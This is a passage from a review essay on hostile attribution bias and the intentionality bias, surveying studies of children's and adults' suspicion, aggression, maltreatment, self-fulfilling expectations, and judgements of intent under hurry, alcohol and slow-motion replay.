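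The boys' anger ratings are also hard to reconcile with the theory. When they imagined somebody ruining their game, they said they would feel angrier (7.5 out of 10) than they reported feeling when it happened in virtual reality (6.8). Greater anger alone therefore doesn't explain why the virtual scene was a better guide to their behaviour in school.

Virtual reality doesn't always give a better measure either. In the Dutch detention centres, hostile attribution in the virtual scenes didn't reliably predict who would break the rules violently over the following two months. It was also almost unrelated to participants' distrust scores on the questionnaire, although both measures are called hostile intent attribution. The scenes may be part of the problem. In one, a character told the participant to get off "their" square, and participants rated his wish to bother them at 8.5 out of 10. He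 did want to bother them, so a high rating is accurate and is little evidence of bias. *Children's Responses to Peer Conflict Scenarios* identifies only one earlier virtual-reality study with children that compared ambiguous provocations with clearly hostile ones. Researchers need that comparison to distinguish a suspicious child from one who is good at spotting hostility.

The strength of the link also depends on which children are studied. In the 2019 meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.27 in ordinary samples, 0.39 in studies that selected the most aggressive children and 0.48 in studies of children in clinical treatment. It was 0.61 for aggressive children whose classmates also rejected them, and 0.30 in samples where researchers measured only aggression, most of which were ordinary samples. Rejected children may have more experience of other children meaning them harm, which would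 make their suspicions less of an error. The effect did not differ reliably by whether the child in the story was a stranger, a classmate, a friend or an enemy, but only four effect sizes involved enemies.

More reliable measures also gave larger effects. The usual index of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when a child's answers to the different stories agree and close to 0 when they don't. In the meta-analysis it ranged from 0.37 to 0.94 and averaged 0.73, and researchers reported it for fewer than half of the effect sizes. Iselin and colleagues' ten stories had an alpha of about 0.6. Inconsistent answers obscure real differences between children, which weakens any correlation. If every study had an alpha of 0.73, correcting for this would raise the average d from 0.33 to about 0.39, so poor measurement probably makes the link look only slightly weaker than it is.

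These influences are difficult to tell apart. Of the 17 effect sizes for rejected children, 15 came from studies that also selected extremely aggressive children, as did all three effect sizes from real encounters. Verhoef and colleagues tried to put the influences into a single statistical model, but only 74 of the 219 effect sizes had the necessary information, and the best-fitting model included none of the influences.

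### What goes with aggression, and what causes it

Whatever the true strength of the link, it can't establish that hostile interpretations cause aggression, because Verhoef and colleagues included only studies that measured both at the same time. An aggressive boy may hit people because he thinks they mean him harm, or he may think so because people he has hit really do want to get back at him. A harsh home could also teach a child both habits. A better test is to change how people interpret provocations and see whether they become less aggressive, as in the trials that *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* (2024) brings together.

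Klein Tuente, Bogaerts and Veling (2019), in *Hostile attribution bias and aggression in adults*, reviewed 25 studies and found small to medium associations between the bias and aggression in groups as different as students and forensic psychiatric patients. The link is therefore unlikely to be limited to childhood. But the evidence on adults is limited too. Most of the studies measured people just once, and the quality of the measures varied enough that Klein Tuente and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary.

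Differences between people can also be a poor guide to changes within one person. Alsem and colleagues give the example of typing, where fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but each typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, aggressive children could be more suspicious than their classmates even if no child becomes more aggressive in the weeks when he is more suspicious. A treatment that aims to reduce a child's suspicions depends on the link between suspicion and aggression within that child.

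Once a week for four weeks, 223 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 filled in a short report. Three questions measured aggression by asking how often the child had fought with someone, kicked or beaten someone, or called someone names. Three more asked how often other people had been mean to the child, been nice to the child or wanted to bother the child. Almost half of the variation in the answers about other people was week-to-week change within the same child. In weeks when children reported more hostility from others than they usually did, they also reported more aggression of their own. The standardised effect, which is on a similar scale to a correlation, was 0.30 within children and 0.49 between children.

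This is the pattern a treatment would need, but the children supplied all the information themselves, and the weekly reports can't show whether the suspicion or the fighting came first. The questions about other people are a bigger problem, because answers to them correlated at only 0.15 to 0.24 with the same children's answers to ambiguous stories, and none of the questions is about ambiguous acts. A boy whose classmates picked on him in the second week would report more meanness and probably more fighting that week, even if he had judged all their motives correctly.

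## Where hostile expectations come from and how they confirm themselves

Dutch children who reported more hostility from others in a given week also reported more fighting, but their weekly reports couldn't show which came first. Longer studies have a better chance of showing this. In *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context* (2015), Dodge, Malone and colleagues followed 1,299 children for four years from about age eight. The children came from 12 groups in nine countries: Jinan, China; Medellín, Colombia; Naples and Rome, Italy; Zarqa, Jordan; Kisumu, Kenya; Manila, the Philippines; the Trollhättan area, Sweden; Chiang Mai, Thailand; and the black, white and Hispanic communities of Durham, North Carolina.

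In the third year, each child heard ten stories like the one about the puddle, judged whether each act was deliberate, and chose one of three reactions to it. The children saw hostile intent in 38.5 percent of the stories and chose an aggressive reaction in 9.8 percent. They and their mothers also answered questionnaires about the children's aggressive behaviour in the second, third and fourth years.

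### The same child in ten stories

Each child gave ten answers, so the researchers could compare answers from the same child, as with the weekly Dutch reports. They report that a child chose aggression 19.6 percent of the time after judging the act hostile and 3.7 percent of the time after judging it an accident. They found the same pattern in all 12 groups.

That fivefold difference probably exaggerates what happens within one child. Weighting the two rates by how often the children gave each judgement gives 0.385 × 0.196 + 0.615 × 0.037, or 9.8 percent, which is the overall rate of aggressive choices. So the percentages seem to come from pooling every story from every child. A boy who always sees hostility and always chooses aggression adds ten stories to the hostile side, which widens the difference even though his answers never vary.

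The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates differences within children from differences between them, which gave an odds ratio of 1.46 (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.96). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The raw percentages imply an odds ratio of more than 6, but a ratio of 1.46 would raise the rate of aggression from 3.7 percent to only about 5.3 percent. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. The link within children is probably real, but it could be much weaker than the percentages suggest. The aggression measured was also what children said they would do, moments after they had named a motive.

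### Suspicion and aggression over time

Children who gave more hostile answers to the stories in the third year later rated themselves as more aggressive, even after the researchers allowed for sex and earlier aggression (a standardised effect of 0.18). Their mothers did not reliably rate them as more aggressive (0.04). The mothers' ratings are the more independent check, because a child who is blunt about everything might both call other children mean and admit to fighting. The later ratings also combined the third and fourth years, so some of them date from the same year as the stories.

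Aggression predicted later suspicion too. Children gave more hostile answers in the third year if they had rated themselves as more aggressive in the second (0.14), or if their mothers had rated them as more aggressive (0.07). Amer (2015), in *Intentions matter*, quotes Dodge as saying that the bias is an early cause of aggression and that other people's reactions then reinforce it in a "vicious cycle". The results are compatible with a cycle but can't show where it begins, since the children were already eight when the study started. The published article is more careful than the quotation and warns that correlations never prove causation.

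### Differences between the twelve groups

Dodge and colleagues also asked whether some groups of children are more aggressive because they are more suspicious. These are the averages for six of the groups, with the questionnaire scores from the third and fourth years combined:

| Group | Stories judged hostile | Aggressive reaction chosen | Aggression, child's rating | Aggression, mother's rating |
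|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarqa | 54.4% | 18.8% | 9.87 | 9.12 |
| Naples | 46.0% | 13.2% | 8.19 | 10.27 |
| Rome | 45.7% | 14.6% | 8.10 | 7.96 |
| Kisumu | 37.5% | 27.9% | 7.12 | 7.45 |
| Manila | 28.8% | 4.7% | 9.72 | 9.74 |
| Jinan | 16.8% | 2.6% | 4.41 | 5.99 |

They conclude that differences in hostile attribution explain a statistically significant part of the differences in aggression, but they give no percentage. They also tested the whole proposed chain, in which a child's group affects his hostile attribution, which affects the reactions he chooses, which affect his aggression in daily life. They say the results support this model, although its p-value of 0.058 just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05.

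Across the 12 group averages, hostile attribution correlates at about 0.64 with the children's own ratings of aggression and 0.39 with their mothers' ratings. Without Jinan, the correlation with the children's ratings falls to 0.39. Twelve groups are too few to support firm conclusions, and some don't fit the pattern well. Children in Manila were the second least suspicious but had some of the highest aggression scores. Children in Kisumu were about average in suspicion but chose aggressive reactions more often than any other group.

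Dodge and colleagues suspect that communities teach children to be vigilant where outsiders have been a real threat, or where there is political conflict or poverty. They point to research on the "culture of honor" in the American South, which encourages people to retaliate when someone dishonours them. But they didn't examine how any of the groups taught its children. They included both Naples and Rome because organised crime has a long history in Naples but not in Rome. Children in the two cities gave almost the same share of hostile answers.

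### Do children start out suspicious?

Dodge argues that all young children begin by treating harm as intended, and that most gradually learn to consider accidents. The Brazilian four-year-olds in *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* gave hostile answers at a rate of 70.5 percent, which seems to support him. The rate was 38.5 percent among the children in the 12 groups, who were about ten when they heard their stories.

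The questions were too different for the drop from 70.5 to 38.5 percent to be treated as learning. The Brazilian children heard one story, in which two bear cubs are playing with blocks when a third, Maria, asks to join in. One of the two refuses because the teacher said that only two could play. The interviewer asked whether that bear was mean. The bear clearly meant to refuse and gave a reason, so a child who answered "mean" may simply have thought it unkind to leave Maria out. The older children had to decide whether somebody had caused harm by accident.

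Van Dijk's Dutch studies allow a fairer comparison, because children of different ages answered the same questions. Between ages three and seven, older children were slightly less likely to give hostile answers, but the correlation with age was −0.14 in both studies, too small to distinguish from zero in either. Benign interpretations could still develop later, or too slowly for samples of that size to detect. Researchers would have to give the same children the same stories over several years to find out.

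### Learning suspicion from a mother

If most children learn to give others the benefit of the doubt, some may learn it less well because their parents don't. In the Brazilian cohort, 74.5 percent of children whose mothers were in the most suspicious third gave the hostile answer, compared with 68.6 percent in the least suspicious third. The gap between income groups was somewhat larger, with 73.2 percent in the poorest fifth of families and 63.6 percent in the richest. Both gaps are small, and a clear majority of children gave the hostile answer in every category.

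A child might copy a suspicious mother's way of explaining other people, but she might also treat him more harshly. If he knocks over a glass of milk and she thinks he did it to annoy her, she is likely to punish him more severely than a mother who thinks he was clumsy would, and he may then learn that people are hostile. Nix, Pinderhughes and colleagues (1999), in *The relation between mothers’ hostile attribution tendencies and children’s externalizing behavior problems*, studied this second route in 277 families, looking at how mothers explained their children's ambiguous misbehaviour, how harshly they disciplined them, and how much trouble the children caused.

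The evidence that children pick up the suspicion itself is mixed. The Brazilian researchers cite a British study in which mothers' hostile attributions when a child was 18 months old predicted the child's own at age five. In another British sample they cite, mothers' suspicions were related to their children's behaviour problems but not to their children's suspicions. Harsh treatment could explain the second result, since it might make a child more aggressive without changing how the child interprets other people's behaviour.

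### Physical abuse

The most influential claim about the origins of the bias is that physical abuse can contribute to it. Dodge, Bates and Pettit (1990), in *Mechanisms in the cycle of violence*, followed a representative sample of 309 children. Those who had been physically abused were more likely to become aggressive, even after the researchers accounted for other ecological and biological risks. They also tended to develop unusual ways of processing social information, which the researchers thought might help explain the aggression. A child whose father hits him without warning has good reason to expect more violence at home, and he may come to expect it at school too.

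*A defensive mindset* (Dodge, Bai and colleagues, 2022) later extended the idea into adulthood, using two long-running American samples, one of which followed 463 children from age five to 32. The study found that the defensive mindset, the single tendency behind the various processing biases, accounted statistically for 38 percent of the link between early abuse and adult imprisonment in one sample and 29 percent in the other. For rejection by other children, the figures were 14 and 7 percent.

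However, abused children differ from others in ways besides the abuse. A father who is quick to take offence and to hit may pass on genes that make his son the same. The household may also be tense, poor or chaotic. Either could make abused children more suspicious on average, even if being hit taught them nothing about other people's motives.

### A test with twins and sisters

Johansson, Rötkönen and Jern (2020), in *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated*, tested this possibility with 2,167 Finnish women who were twins or sisters of twins. In 2006, the women answered questions about physical, emotional and sexual abuse and about neglect in childhood. Seven years later, they rated their own aggression and judged people's motives in eight ambiguous stories, such as one in which someone bumps the reader's arm and makes her spill her coffee.

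Across the whole sample, the results looked like the American ones. Women who remembered more maltreatment saw more hostility (a standardised effect of 0.15), and those who saw more hostility were more aggressive (0.18). But seeing more hostility accounted for only about a seventh of the total link between maltreatment and aggression.

The researchers then compared women within 379 pairs of twins or sisters. Sisters who grow up together share a home and many of their genes, and identical twins share essentially all of them. If maltreatment itself makes people suspicious, the sister who suffered more of it should be more suspicious.

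| | Whole sample | Within all pairs | Within identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltreatment and hostile attribution | 0.15 | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.20) |
| Hostile attribution and aggression | 0.18 | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.24) |

The link between maltreatment and suspicion nearly disappeared within pairs of sisters. This is a serious problem for the idea that maltreatment causes the bias, but it doesn't refute it. The confidence intervals (in brackets) still include 0.15, the figure for the whole sample. Memories of childhood are also imprecise, and comparing two sisters magnifies the errors, because much of the difference between their answers may be noise. And if seeing her sister maltreated makes a girl just as suspicious as being maltreated herself, comparing the two won't show the effect.

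The Finnish women also differ from the children in the 1990 study. They were in their thirties when they judged the stories, they reported little maltreatment on average, and the questions covered much more than physical abuse. Severe beatings may make a five-year-old suspicious, with the effect fading by 33. The Brazilian cohort is closer in age but doesn't support the theory. Among the 401 children whose carers reported some maltreatment, 72.5 percent gave the hostile answer, compared with 70.3 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

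The link between suspicion and aggression held up better. Within all pairs it was as strong as in the whole sample, so a shared home is unlikely to explain it. It was weaker and uncertain within the 131 identical pairs, so shared genes could still be part of the explanation. But genes clearly don't fully determine how suspicious someone will be, because identical twins' hostile attribution scores correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.16 for other twins and sisters. Even allowing for imprecise measurement, experiences that one twin had and the other didn't, including how other people treated her, could explain much of the difference between them.

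### How retaliation creates the evidence

A suspicious child can provoke real hostility from other children. Suppose one boy trips and falls against another, who thinks it was deliberate and punches him. The boy who tripped sees the punch as unprovoked, so he may hit back or tell his friends to keep away. The boy who punched him then remembers this hostility, which seems to confirm that the bump was deliberate.

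Exclusion can sustain a child's expectation of hostility even without more fights. A boy nobody plays with has fewer chances to see a classmate bump into him, apologise and help him up. Researchers measure this kind of rejection by asking children which classmates they like and dislike. According to *Chronic Childhood Peer Rejection is Associated with Heightened Neural Responses*, children whom many classmates dislike and few like tend to remain rejected, even in a new social setting.

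Lansford, Malone and colleagues (2010), in *Developmental cascades of peer rejection, social information processing biases, and aggression*, looked for the whole cycle in 585 children assessed 12 times between kindergarten and third grade. Peer rejection and problems in processing social information each predicted more of the other later, and both predicted more aggression later. Aggression also predicted more rejection later, and through that rejection it predicted later processing problems.

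That last result fits the idea that children become more suspicious because others turn against them, rather than because they have got used to hitting people. But the study measured processing problems as a group, so it isn't specific evidence about hostile attribution. Lansford and colleagues write of "effects", although the study did not randomly assign children to be popular or disliked.

In *Relational aggression victimization and adjustment during middle childhood*, Ostrov and Godleski (2015) found a similar pattern over a longer gap between measurements. They studied relational aggression, or hurting people through their relationships, such as by leaving them out or spreading rumours. Among 1,035 children, those who were more relationally aggressive in third grade suffered more relational aggression in sixth grade, even after the researchers controlled for sex and physical aggression.

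### An expectation planted by an experimenter

Experimenters have to assign an expectation at random to show that it can change another person's behaviour. Snyder and Swann (1978) did this in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, with 108 male students in 36 groups of three strangers. Two men in each group sat in adjacent rooms and competed to be the faster to release a key after a signal. They took turns controlling a "noise weapon", which played a sound into the opponent's headphones at any of six levels, from inoffensive to very irritating but not painful.

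Before they started, one man in each pair saw a questionnaire that his opponent had supposedly filled in. In half the pairs, it described someone who loved contact sports and considered himself aggressive, competitive and cruel. In the other half, it described a kind, cooperative man who liked sailing and writing poetry. Snyder and Swann had written both questionnaires and handed them out at random, so the answers had nothing to do with the real opponent.

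The man with the questionnaire used the noise weapon first. Among the men who expected a hostile opponent, 61 percent chose settings that averaged in the upper half of the range, compared with 28 percent of those who expected a gentle one. One man later explained, "I was just playing his game." The opponents knew nothing about the questionnaires, but they responded in a similar way. Those labelled hostile chose noise settings that averaged about 4.0, compared with 3.1 for those labelled gentle. At the end, the men who had expected hostility rated their opponents as more aggressive and didn't seem to realise that they had contributed to that aggression.

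The opponent then played a new game against the third man, who had seen no questionnaire. The experimenters had told half the opponents that people's use of the noise weapon reflects what kind of person they are. In this group, the men labelled hostile averaged 4.3 in the new game and those labelled gentle averaged 2.7. The difference was there from the first round, before the new partner had made any noise. The experimenters had told the other half that people respond to how their opponent treats them. For these men, the old label made no reliable difference (3.4 and 3.8).

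Snyder and Swann write that the first set of men "had become truly hostile persons". That claim is much too strong, since the men had only played the same noisy game twice in one session, and each average in the second game comes from only nine men. The main result from the first game is better supported, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the suspicious men had simply met more hostile opponents.

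It is less clear how often this happens outside a laboratory. *Construing and constructing others* (2007) examines how people elicit the behaviour they expect from others, whatever those others are really like. Snyder and Swann discuss an earlier example from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, but both do worse if both compete than if both cooperate. Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski found that competitive players drew competition even from cooperative partners and believed that everyone was competitive, while cooperative players believed that people varied. Critics replied that the game might be responsible, because someone who faces a competitive partner has few ways to respond other than competing. The noise game is open to a similar objection, because a child who gets an undeserved shove in a school corridor can also walk away, laugh it off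 or fetch a teacher.

### The same ten knocks

Two children who are treated the same at first can soon have different experiences. Suppose two girls are each bumped ten times in a corridor, once deliberately and nine times by accident, and each bump is ambiguous. The suspicious girl retaliates after eight of the ten bumps and her friend after two. If half of all retaliations provoke a hostile act in return, the suspicious girl suffers four such acts and her friend suffers one.

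By now, some classmates have seen the suspicious girl hit people who bumped into her by accident, and have decided that she deserves to be knocked into. Three of the next ten knocks she gets are deliberate, while her friend still gets one in ten. Both girls retaliate as often as before.

| Hostile acts received | Suspicious girl | Her friend |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate knocks, first ten | 1 | 1 |
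| Returned after her retaliation | 4 | 1 |
| Deliberate knocks, next ten | 3 | 1 |
| Returned after her retaliation | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 4 |

The suspicious girl has now received three times as many hostile acts as her friend, although they started in the same corridor with the same classmates. She isn't imagining it if she says that people are always picking on her. The numbers depend heavily on how her classmates respond. If they never hit back or held a grudge, each girl would have received two hostile acts, and the suspicious girl would have had no new evidence for her suspicions. If fights usually lasted several rounds, the gap would be wider than the table shows.

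### When the child is right

The suspicious girl's expectation of three deliberate knocks in ten would have been wrong at the start of the example but exactly right by the second set. A psychologist who then asked her about an imaginary bump might mistake her accurate description of her classmates' behavior for bias.

A bullied child who hears one of Dodge's ten stories may well imagine one of the bullies. Knowing how often her classmates harm her on purpose would help researchers judge her answers, but only if they also knew who started each conflict. The first set of encounters has 14 in total, made up of ten knocks and four acts of revenge. If the suspicious girl counts every hostile act, she gets five out of 14. If she leaves out the revenge, she gets one out of ten, the same as her friend.

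An expectation that is accurate in one place can be wrong in another. A boy with a violent father may be right to flinch at a raised arm at home, but at school a raised arm usually means that someone wants to answer a question. If he flinches there too, he is applying a reasonable lesson too widely, and he can correct it only if he stays calm long enough to notice the difference.

Even an accurate expectation may mislead a child about what to do. The suspicious girl can correctly predict seven hostile acts from her next ten knocks if she keeps retaliating after eight of them. If she let every knock pass, the four acts of revenge would stop immediately, leaving the three deliberate knocks. Those might become rarer as her reputation improved, or her classmates might decide that she was now an easy target. She can't tell which from experience, because she has never let every knock pass.

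## Judging accidents in a hurry: the intentionality bias

A child knocked down in a corridor has only a moment to decide whether someone did it on purpose. If Rosset is right that people judge acts intentional by default, they should do so more often when rushed. Her evidence came from three experiments with adults, which Eisenkoeck (2019) describes in detail in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*.

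In the first, people read short sentences and marked whether each action generally happened on purpose or by accident. Some sentences, such as "She baked a cake" and "He sneezed from allergies", had an obvious answer. The others were ambiguous. Most of these described things that usually happen by accident ("She broke the vase"), and the rest described things people usually do on purpose ("He ripped the piece of paper"). Half the participants had 5 seconds for each sentence and half had 2.4 seconds.

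People called 15 percent of the vase-type sentences intentional when they had 5 seconds, and 22 percent when they had 2.4 seconds. The set had 22 such sentences, so hurry changed about one and a half answers per person. For the paper-type sentences, the rate was 69 percent with more time and 66 percent with less, which was not a reliable difference.

Even in a hurry, people answered "by accident" to nearly four in five of the vase-type sentences. If they start by assuming intent, most have changed their minds within 2.4 seconds. Rosset infers this initial assumption from the small shift and from her other two experiments.

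In one, she asked people to describe the ambiguous actions but didn't tell them that the actions might be accidents. People mostly described deliberate acts, even for the vase. In the other, people judged 12 unambiguous sentences and then took a surprise memory test. People who had judged whether the acts were intentional remembered more of the accidents than those who had judged whether the acts were pleasant. Rosset reasoned that people remember what they have thought hard about, so recognising an accident must take extra thought. Alternatively, accidents may stand out more when the question is about intent.

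### Intention first, accident second

Rosset explains these results with a two-stage account. Someone who reads "She broke the vase" first assumes, quickly and automatically, that she meant to. The reader can then override that assumption by considering other causes, such as a slippery vase, but this slower step requires time, attention and some knowledge of how accidents happen.

Rosset and Rottman argued in 2014 that children see intentions early and gradually learn to recognise accidents, which reverses a common view that they gradually learn to recognise intentions. Eisenkoeck describes a 1978 study by Smith that fits this argument. Children watched films of various movements, and four-year-olds thought all of them were intentional, even when an umbrella had hooked someone's arm. Six-year-olds, like adults, tended to call a movement intentional only when the person had acted voluntarily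 and meant the result.

If the account is right, people should call more acts deliberate when they are rushed, drunk or busy remembering something else, and fewer as they grow up.

### Does hurry add bias or guesswork?

Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, repeated the time-pressure test and reported that hurrying did not make people more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional. People also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing an accident took an extra step. But the failure to replicate is less clear than the paper's title suggests. According to Eisenkoeck, the effect was absent for the vase-type sentences but significant when Hughes and colleagues combined both types of ambiguous sentence. She also notes that their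 sample was smaller than Rosset's.

Eisenkoeck's own replication was larger, with 294 people in the main analysis. It reproduced Rosset's main result, but the other sentences moved too. The last column of this table shows what would happen if hurried people answered exactly as the others did, except that they guessed at random on 15 percent of the sentences:

| Type of sentence | Judged intentional, 5 seconds | Judged intentional, 2.4 seconds | Predicted from guessing alone |
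|---|---|---|---|
| Usually accidental | 26.8% | 32.3% | 30.3% |
| Usually deliberate | 73.0% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Clearly accidental | 5.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Clearly deliberate | 96.0% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

A random guess is right half the time, so guessing pulls every rate towards 50 percent. People who guess will therefore call accidents intentional more often and deliberate acts intentional less often. Guessing alone could produce roughly the pattern Eisenkoeck found, without any bias towards intention.

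Guessing could also explain Rosset's figures. Her hurried participants can't have been guessing about everything, because they still called 98 percent of the clearly deliberate acts intentional. But if they guessed on a fifth of the ambiguous sentences, they would have called 22 percent of the vase type and 65 percent of the paper type intentional, close to the actual rates of 22 and 66 percent.

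Eisenkoeck tried to remove inattentive people by excluding anyone who got more than one obvious sentence wrong. Among the 207 who remained, hurry still raised the rate for the vase-type sentences, from 23.1 to 28.2 percent, while the paper-type rate barely moved (73.8 and 74.3 percent). This is better evidence for Rosset, because guessing should have lowered the paper-type rate. However, the exclusions removed 41 percent of the hurried group and only 21 percent of the others, so the two groups were no longer comparable. Eisenkoeck had already dropped people who missed too many sentences, most of them in the hurried group, and she suspects that those who remained were unusually quick responders. Hurry may well have the kind of effect Rosset proposed, but it would be small, about one sentence in 22.

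### Grapefruit cocktails

Alcohol impairs the controlled thinking that the second stage is supposed to need. For *There Is No Such Thing as an Accident* (2010), Bègue, Bushman and colleagues recruited 92 Frenchmen for a supposed food-tasting study by a fictitious company. Each man drank three glasses of a grapefruit, mint and lemon cocktail. For half of them, it contained enough alcohol to bring their blood alcohol to about 0.10 percent. The researchers told half of each group that they were drinking alcohol and the other half that they weren't, and sprayed alcohol on the rims of the glasses to make the claim that the drinks were alcoholic convincing. This design separates the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one has drunk it.

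The men then judged 50 sentences, 20 of them ambiguous. Among the 80 men in the analysis, those who had drunk alcohol called 43 percent of the ambiguous acts intentional, compared with 36 percent for the sober men (d = 0.43). Bègue and colleagues report the difference as significant at p < 0.05, but their test statistic, F(1, 76) = 3.75, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The averages for the four groups are harder to explain:

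| | Told it was alcoholic | Told it was alcohol-free |
|---|---|---|
| Drank alcohol | 40% | 45% |
| Drank no alcohol | 40% | 32% |

All of the difference comes from the men who thought their drink was alcohol-free. In ordinary life, drunk people usually know they have been drinking and sober people know they haven't, so the most realistic comparison is between drunk men who knew they had been drinking (40 percent) and sober men who knew they hadn't (32 percent). But sober men who thought they had been drinking also reached 40 percent, so belief could explain that gap just as well as alcohol could. With about 20 men in each group, the gap could also be due to chance.

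### A finger on a button

Remembering digits occupies people's minds with fewer side effects than hurry, which can make them anxious, or alcohol, which affects many abilities at once. Eisenkoeck combined it with a task that Moore and Pope introduced in 2014. Participants watch clips of a hand with one finger strapped to a key. They are told that in some clips the person presses the key and in others a hidden pulley drags the finger down, but every clip shows the same finger being pulled. Moore and Pope's participants judged the movement intentional 64 percent of the time.

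In two experiments, some of Eisenkoeck's participants also had to hold one or six digits in memory. In the first, with 42 people, the digits made almost no difference to their judgments. In the second, with 323 people, participants judged 59 percent of the movements intentional when they had nothing to remember and 63 percent when they had six digits to remember. That difference was not significant, but its uncertainty range of about −1 to 9 percentage points doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one Rosset found for hurry.

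In a separate study of 312 people, age made no reliable difference either. The youngest participant was 12, though, so most of the learning that Rosset and Rottman describe could already have happened.

Tidoni and colleagues found that whether people judge a finger movement intentional depends heavily on the finger's posture. They filmed two models and analysed the answers of 41 people. When the finger was bent, as it would be in an ordinary button press, people judged the movement intentional about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent when it was straight. Moore and Pope's 64 percent is therefore less direct evidence of a bias than it looks, even though the finger never moved by choice. The same experiment with only straight fingers might have suggested a bias towards seeing movements as accidental.

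The speed of the answers also counts against an automatic assumption of intent. People answered "intentional" faster than "unintentional" for the bent finger (0.62 versus 0.70 seconds), but slower for the straight one (0.72 versus 0.59 seconds). They seem to have answered faster when the posture fitted their answer. Still, they couldn't answer until about a third of a second after the finger stopped, which may have been long enough to correct a first impression.

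### What the sentences imply

Rosset noted that her wording might favour intention. English speakers often mark an accident with "by mistake" or with the passive ("the vase got broken"), so "She broke the vase" may suggest a deliberate act because it lacks those signs. A hurried reader might then be drawing a conclusion about language rather than about people.

Judgments of intent also depend on how specifically a sentence describes an act. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, told 56 students about a businessman who gave $10 million to a school for underprivileged children. In one version he chose to do it, and in the other a group had threatened to kill him if he didn't. The students rated how intentional his actions were from 1 to 7. The threat lowered ratings from 6.2 to 4.8 for concrete descriptions, such as writing the cheque,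 and from 5.7 to 2.4 for abstract ones, such as helping the children. Most of Rosset's sentences are concrete, which may make people look less thoughtful about intent than they are.

It's also possible that assuming intent is usually correct. People do most things on purpose, so a high prior for intention is sensible when there is no other information. Rosset asked about what generally happens, so a 69 percent rate for torn paper might be accurate. Whether 22 percent is too high for broken vases depends on how many vases people break deliberately. But a high prior doesn't fully explain the effect of hurry. If rushed people were just relying more on the assumption that most acts are deliberate, they should also have called more of the paper-type acts intentional, and they didn't.

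### When a slower look makes things worse

Slow-motion replay can make an act seem more intentional, even though it gives viewers more time to recognise an accident. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments in which 1,610 people watched surveillance footage of a real murder or broadcast replays of violent contact in professional football. Those who saw the slow version judged the act more intentional, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. They felt this even when they knew how much time had really passed, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*.

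Four further experiments, with 2,737 people, tested whether seeing both speeds would solve the problem. Seeing both reduced the effect but didn't remove it, according to the abstract reprinted by Bownds (2016) in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who saw both were still almost twice as likely to vote for first-degree murder as those who saw only normal speed.

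Rosset's participants had more or less time for their own thinking. Slow motion instead changes how much time the other person seems to have had. The two-stage account can accommodate this, because a careful second stage that works from misleading evidence will confirm the first impression. But it does mean that a longer look at an act won't reliably correct a mistaken judgement of intent. (The experiments don't establish which playback speed gives the more accurate verdict, only that speed affects it.)

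People don't always see more intent when someone appears to have had more time to act, either. Tidoni and colleagues varied how long the hand stayed still before the finger moved. They expected a longer wait to affect people's judgements, but overall it didn't. For the bent finger, people saw intent 72 percent of the time after a wait of 0.4 seconds and 60 percent after about 1.7 seconds.

### From deliberate to hostile

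Rosset's participants were not asked whether anyone meant harm. "She woke the baby up", for example, can describe a mother deliberately waking him to feed him. Sunderrajan (2021), in *Are actions better than inactions*, found that people spontaneously think of actions as more intentional than inactions and as having better outcomes. So a general readiness to see intent need not make people suspicious.

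Bègue and colleagues move too quickly from judging an act deliberate to judging it hostile. They suggest that a drunk man bumped in a crowded bar is more likely to think the bump was deliberate, and so to start a fight. They cite Orobio de Castro's 2002 meta-analysis as evidence that the intentionality bias contributes to aggression, but that review was about hostile attribution in children. Their own experiment measured neither hostility nor aggression.

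Judging an act intentional leads to judging it hostile when the act does harm, the other person seems to have known it would, and no innocent purpose comes to mind. The stories psychologists use with aggressive children come close to meeting all three conditions. If a child deliberately bumps someone wearing new shoes into a puddle, there are few friendly explanations. "On purpose" and "to be mean" are then almost the same answer, though they are quite different answers when the act is tearing a piece of paper.

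A person's apparent attitude can also affect whether people judge his actions to be intentional. Monroe and colleagues describe an experiment by Guglielmo and Malle about a company boss whose profitable new programme harms the environment. When he said he didn't care about the harm, 82 percent of people said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When he expressed regret, 40 percent did. The decision and the damage were the same, so people were using his attitude to decide what he had intended. A man who is bumped by someone he already dislikes may likewise conclude that it was deliberate because he thinks the person is hostile.

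## Seeing agents in a foggy forest: threat, lost control and false detections

A man who is bumped in a bar may be wrong about why somebody bumped him, but a woman who hears a branch crack behind her in a dark wood may be wrong about whether anybody is there. Most people have mistaken the wind for a burglar at some point, and a popular theory holds that evolution made them prone to this mistake.

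The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed the theory in 1980 to explain religion, and expanded it in his 1993 book *Faces in the Clouds*. Andersen (2019) summarises the argument in *Predictive coding in agency detection*. What people see and hear is always ambiguous, so they bet on the interpretation that matters most to them. A walker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a little time, but failing to recognise a real bear may kill her. Over many generations, people who tended to make the safer mistake left more descendants, who now also see faces in clouds and angry gods in thunderstorms.

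In 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD). He expected it to be most active when people are hunting or think that something is hunting them. He came to give it a smaller role in religion than Guthrie did, arguing that its false alarms mainly strengthen and spread beliefs in gods and ghosts that a culture already has.

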